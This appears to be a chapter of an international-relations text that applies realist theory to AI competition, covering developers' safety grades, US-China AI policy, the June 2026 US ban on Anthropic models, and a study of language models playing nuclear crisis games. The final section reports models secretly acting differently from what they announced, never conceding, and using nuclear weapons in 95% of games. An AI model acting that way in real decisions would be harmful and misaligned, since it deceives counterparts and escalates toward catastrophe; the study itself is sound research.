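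We could add more companies, but they would be less alike. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave seven developers in the summer of 2025 for how prepared they were for extreme risks from future AI. None got more than a D, but the scores ranged from 1.0 for Anthropic and 0.77 for Google DeepMind to 0.33 for Meta, 0.23 for xAI and 0 for the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Because of this range, the grades support a typical-conduct claim less strongly than they seem to at first.

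The companies' positions might explain some of these differences. In Roussel and colleagues' race model, a laggard can have a reason to race when the frontrunner does not. A company that is behind may also have less money to spend on planning for extreme risks, and Chinese companies answer to a different government. Or the companies' leaders may care about different things. We can't tell from one set of grades which of these explanations are right, and the grades also depend on what the institute considers a good plan.

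Even OpenAI and Anthropic are only roughly equal. Lotz describes Anthropic as at the forefront of development, and Waltz thought the strongest actor has the most freedom. Anthropic may have delayed its next model because its leaders are unusually cautious, or because a company at the front can tolerate a six-week delay. If it kept delaying models for safety after falling to second or third, that would be evidence that its leaders' caution explains the delay.

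Companies' stated reasons for their decisions may also be inaccurate. A company that wants to release a model quickly can say that its competitors leave it no choice, which sounds better than saying that it wants the revenue. Anthropic's policy change in 2026 fits equally well with the view that competition forced it to give up a promise it would have liked to keep and the view that the promise had become inconvenient. Similarly, a developer that is short of computer chips, or whose new model isn't working, might prefer to say that it is delaying for safety.

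A company that loosened its safeguards only because of a careless rival should tighten them again once the rival improves, so one way to test such explanations is to see whether it does. OpenAI's framework has a clause on when the company may lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but the clause does not commit it to raising them again afterwards. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead is easier to test, because the company made it in advance. But Anthropic decides whether it is clearly ahead, so outsiders would need their own estimate of its lead to tell whether it had kept the promise.

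## Why governments in similar positions choose different AI policies

Governments also have to judge how strong they are compared with their rivals, and their policies can lag behind a shift in power because they are slow to notice it. Britain's relative decline was under way by the 1890s. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, the Truman administration recognised how far Britain had fallen only in 1947, and the shock pushed it into actively containing the Soviet Union.

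In *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), Gideon Rose reviewed several books, including Christensen's, and called their shared approach neoclassical realism. The approach is meant to explain the behaviour of individual states.

### Power, perceptions and institutions

Neoclassical realists start, as Waltz did, from relative power. In Rose's summary, a country's material power is the main influence on how ambitious its foreign policy is, so a country that grows richer and stronger will usually want more influence abroad. But power affects policy only indirectly, because leaders must judge how strong their country and its rivals are and then act through their own state's institutions.

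Suppose two equally strong countries have a neighbour that has just doubled its army. The president of one sees this as a threat and can order new tanks by decree. The prime minister of the other thinks the neighbour is arming against somebody else, and would need parliament's approval for a bigger budget. Neorealism gives no reason to expect the two countries to act differently, but a neoclassical realist would expect the president to arm soon and the prime minister to wait, perhaps until a border incident makes the prime minister reconsider.

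Incidents matter because leaders don't change their views gradually. Fareed Zakaria found that American statesmen's view of their country's power shifted suddenly, and that wars and other crises influenced it more than statistics did. If this is true in general, policy should stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly.

This approach can therefore address particular governments, a subject Waltz mostly left to others. The British official of 1935 could have used it to organise what he knew about German aircraft, Baldwin's beliefs and the voters.

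But without the account Waltz demanded of how the variables fit together, scholars can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a threatened state doesn't arm, they can say that its leaders misjudged the threat or that its parliament obstructed them.

Only two countries lead in AI, which makes it especially hard to choose between explanations for their policies. The United States and China differ in their party systems, their courts, the freedom of their companies and much else. If their AI policies differ too, any of these differences could explain why. Suppose there are 16 of them, and that any other country is equally likely to resemble the United States or China on each. Comparing one more country would rule out about half of the 16, and it would take about four such comparisons to get down to a single explanation.

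One safeguard is to measure the causes independently of the result. William Wohlforth, whom Rose also discusses, warns that anyone who defines power as control over outcomes has to infer it from outcomes, and then can't use it to explain them. Neoclassical realists therefore measure power by material resources. They need to be just as careful about beliefs. If a scholar claims that a president failed to notice a threat, the evidence should be a memo or speech from before the decision, not the decision itself.

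### Two AI powers with similar aims

*Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) applies neoclassical realism to the military AI competition between the United States and China. Şahin argues that competition pushes both countries towards the same goals: combining data from land, sea and air, connecting sensors directly to weapons, building autonomous systems and speeding up command decisions.

According to Şahin, the United States and China organise AI development differently. In the American model, which Şahin calls Networked AI Governance, companies, universities and government agencies develop AI separately, and the armed forces adopt it piece by piece. Şahin attributes this to a pluralist political system and powerful private companies. In the Chinese model, State-Centric AI Governance, the party-state plans AI development centrally and combines civilian and military work.

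Şahin supports the description of China with two official documents from 2017, one from the State Council, China's cabinet, and one from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Official plans are good evidence of what leaders wanted when they wrote them, but weaker evidence of how ministries, companies and army units work together nine years later, because governments often fail to carry out their plans.

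The study also has the two-country problem. Şahin attributes the difference to political institutions, but the two countries' positions might explain it just as well. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. The two countries are each other's chief rival, but their positions differ greatly in this respect. A country that is short of chips has good reason to direct them centrally to the most important projects, whatever its political institutions.

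Kahl argues that the United States and China are on different paths. They compete in several areas, including the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons, and a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thinks American firms will most likely stay ahead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines.

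A neorealist could accept most of this. When one company has far more money than another, the poorer one often sells a cheaper product, and we can explain that without studying its board. China may similarly be concentrating on cheap models because it is short of computing power. We could test this by watching what China does as the shortage eases. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers. If Chinese firms got many more such chips and still concentrated on cheap models and robots, China's domestic circumstances would be the better explanation.

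Like Kahl, Späth (2026) denies in *The Great AI Game* that there is a single AI race, but Späth's reason is that the United States and China are in a different contest from all other states. Späth regards AI as "first-past-the-post" for these two leaders, because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them dominates. No other state can secure every layer of the technology, from chips to models, so the others can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Späth and Kahl therefore disagree about the United States and China.

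Späth's own evidence somewhat supports Kahl on this point. Späth observes that developers of open-source models have consistently caught up with the most advanced models within months. If that continues, coming first gives a country only a short advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a winner-takes-all race. However, Späth warns that the pattern may end if leading companies find ways to stop others from copying their models.

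Späth's division between the two leaders and everyone else is structural, since what a state should do depends on its position. But Späth also thinks most states are making a mistake by trying to compete at the frontier, where they cannot win. If so, they are misjudging their position, and we need to know what their leaders believe to predict what they will do.

### Similar spending and different methods

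Governments have also adopted similar policies, which supports a structural claim. According to Späth, the United States has offered the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for factories in Arizona. Germany is subsidising a TSMC factory in Dresden, and Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into a domestic chip start-up, Rapidus. These countries have quite different political systems, but all depend on a few suppliers, and TSMC alone makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips. China and the United States are both trying to develop their own versions of the Dutch machines that print circuits onto chips.

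In February 2026, American planners used a Pentagon system that ran on Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. This fits Şahin's claim that the American armed forces adopt AI from private companies piece by piece. But it also means that both countries now combine civilian and military AI, so their military use of AI also differs only in degree.

The two governments' methods differ more than their aims. Späth reports that since late 2025 China has required chipmakers to use at least 50% domestically made equipment when they add capacity. Späth calls this a law but cites a Reuters report rather than an official text, so its legal form is uncertain. The American government negotiated with TSMC and paid it to come to the United States. This difference in methods is roughly what Şahin's two models predict.

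Yet the American government also uses compulsion. It has extended its export rules to foreign products with no obvious American content, and has threatened to cut off American parts to press the Netherlands not to license exports of chipmaking machines to China. It may have paid TSMC to build in Arizona only because it could not order a foreign company to do so, but it can give orders to an American AI company much more easily.

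The structural account predicts the broad direction of policy fairly well. Governments that fear dependence spend heavily on chips, and the two leading powers put AI into their armed forces. It predicts less well which methods governments choose. These examples also all developed over years, while policy can change within days.

### The American U-turns of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and technology company leaders.

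On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had contained the same assurance, although some officials had earlier talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines.

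Ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it had to disable both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

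Relative power can't explain this sequence. Data centres take years to build, so America's share of the world's computing power could hardly have changed between 2 and 12 June, or between 12 and 30 June. China was the main rival throughout.

A government that fears falling behind China has a reason to let its companies release models quickly and a reason to keep those models out of foreign hands. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A forecaster who relied on the rivalry alone would have had no more reason to predict a ban than to predict none.

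In fairness, Waltz claimed to be better at predicting what would happen than when. A new AI model can also change a government's situation faster than the balance of power can shift. If officials discovered in early June that Mythos 5 could do something alarming, any government in their position might have reacted. The cause would then be outside domestic politics, but it would still have affected policy through what officials believed about the model.

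Domestic politics may explain some AI policy choices. Transformer's opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and that the ban was another way to hurt Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's attempt to limit military uses of Claude.

The feud does not seem to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faced restrictions too. Stratfor reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic was treated more harshly, since it had to withdraw models its customers were already using, while OpenAI had to limit a launch. The feud could explain that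 difference, but so could the timing of the two releases.

Rivalries within the administration may explain some of the earlier changes. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes the June order as a win for officials concerned about safety and a loss for the faction around Sacks. The commentator thinks the only major change from the shelved draft was cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. If so, the calls from Sacks and the technology leaders only delayed the order by 12 days and weakened one part of it.

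American institutions help explain the form of the ban. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the Trump administration usually relies on broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary procedures. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit for the ban. In May 2025 the administration had already rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

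The order's wording also left room for the ban, because the assurance about licensing applied to only one section and a later clause preserved all the powers agencies already had by law. An analyst who read the whole text on 3 June, and knew how the administration liked to govern, could have said that a sudden order against a single company was more likely than a licensing law. That forecast would have been useful, though it would not have given the date or the company's name.

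Events in June also tested Şahin's model. Şahin's article describes a distributed American system in which private companies have a decisive role. Five weeks after the journal accepted the article on 6 May, the government made a leading company switch off its best models. But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and technology leaders had apparently managed to delay an executive order. The evidence from those two months is mixed, and we don't have a comparable account of how China treated its own companies in the same weeks.

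The direction of American policy since then may matter more than the U-turns. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. The report considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written in October, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. If the American government keeps tightening its control over the most capable models, the American and Chinese systems will become more alike. Waltz would have expected rivals to copy one another in this way, and Şahin's distinction between the two models would then be less useful.

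### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Since no one can rerun June 2026 with a different president, researchers can study the effect of the decision-maker by putting different players into the same imaginary crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and concluded that the players' characteristics mattered more than their situation.

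Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. One country had the better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger conventional forces. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced its own, and then secretly chose what to do, which could differ from what it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both actions took effect simultaneously, and the side that escalated further gained territory. A big enough lead in territory ended the game.

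Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. That makes 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended. These were the results when different models played each other:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
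| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Payne takes the results of crisis games between AI models as evidence against the view, attributed to Waltz and Mearsheimer, that states with similar capabilities should behave similarly whoever leads them. Some of the evidence comes from a scenario about the credibility of an alliance. Payne scored the models' options on a scale that rose to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models did not see the scores. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis reached 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went above 125, which is nuclear signalling, in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 also lost all its open-ended games against other models, despite having more nuclear strength than its opponents.

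The simulation shows that the players mattered. But deadlines, which are part of the situation and apply to both sides, reversed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, and the median of its highest escalation scores rose from 175 to 900. Payne counts only material capabilities as structure, which is close to Waltz's definition, but a broader definition would include deadlines.

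We can compare the two influences by asking how many of the 18 games between different models a forecaster could have called correctly:

- Someone who knew only whether there was a deadline would have had no basis for picking a winner, and would have got about 9 right by guessing.
- Someone who knew only which models were playing, and always picked the one with the better overall record in that pairing, would have got 11 right. Claude beat Gemini five times out of six, but the other two pairings were tied.
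- Someone who knew both would have got 15 right.

These figures overstate how well a forecaster would do, because they use the same results to make the predictions and to test them. Even so, knowing the players helped only a little without knowing about the deadline. A neoclassical realist would expect this, because the same pressure affected the players differently. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline, while Claude's median peak stayed at about 850 with or without one.

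Claude's results also show why an actor's success is a poor guide to its conduct. Its win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline, although it escalated about as far in both. Three of its four defeats were against GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three of their open-ended games. Most of this drop therefore came from a change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence. If deadlines had made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, the chance that none fell in the four open-ended games would have been about 3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadlines may not have been the cause either, because Payne built them into particular scenarios that also differed in subject, such as an alliance or the survival of a regime.

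Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and none of the models chose any of them in about 650 decisions. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Someone could have correctly predicted before the tournament that no model would ever give way, without knowing how the models differed.

That uniformity could have a structural cause, since whichever side escalated further gained territory under the rules. It could also arise because companies train such models on much the same human writing. To separate these causes, Payne could change the rules so that concessions sometimes benefited the side that made them, and see whether the models began to concede.

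To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear option short of all-out war, and an accident turned it into all-out war, which neither player had chosen. A forecaster who had predicted GPT-5.2's choices perfectly would still have been wrong about how those games ended.

It would be risky to apply any of this to real governments. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas the models used them in 95% of the simulated crises. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Each model in Payne's simulation played an entire state by itself, with no parliament, rival advisers or companies lobbying it, so we can learn something from the simulation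 about how leaders' judgements affect policy but almost nothing about how institutions do.

Payne's results are also weaker evidence against Waltz than they appear. Waltz never claimed to predict how one leader would act in one crisis, and he relied partly on selection, which the tournament left out. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but stayed in the tournament. If losers had been removed, it would have been out after its first defeat, and the remaining players would all have been aggressive.
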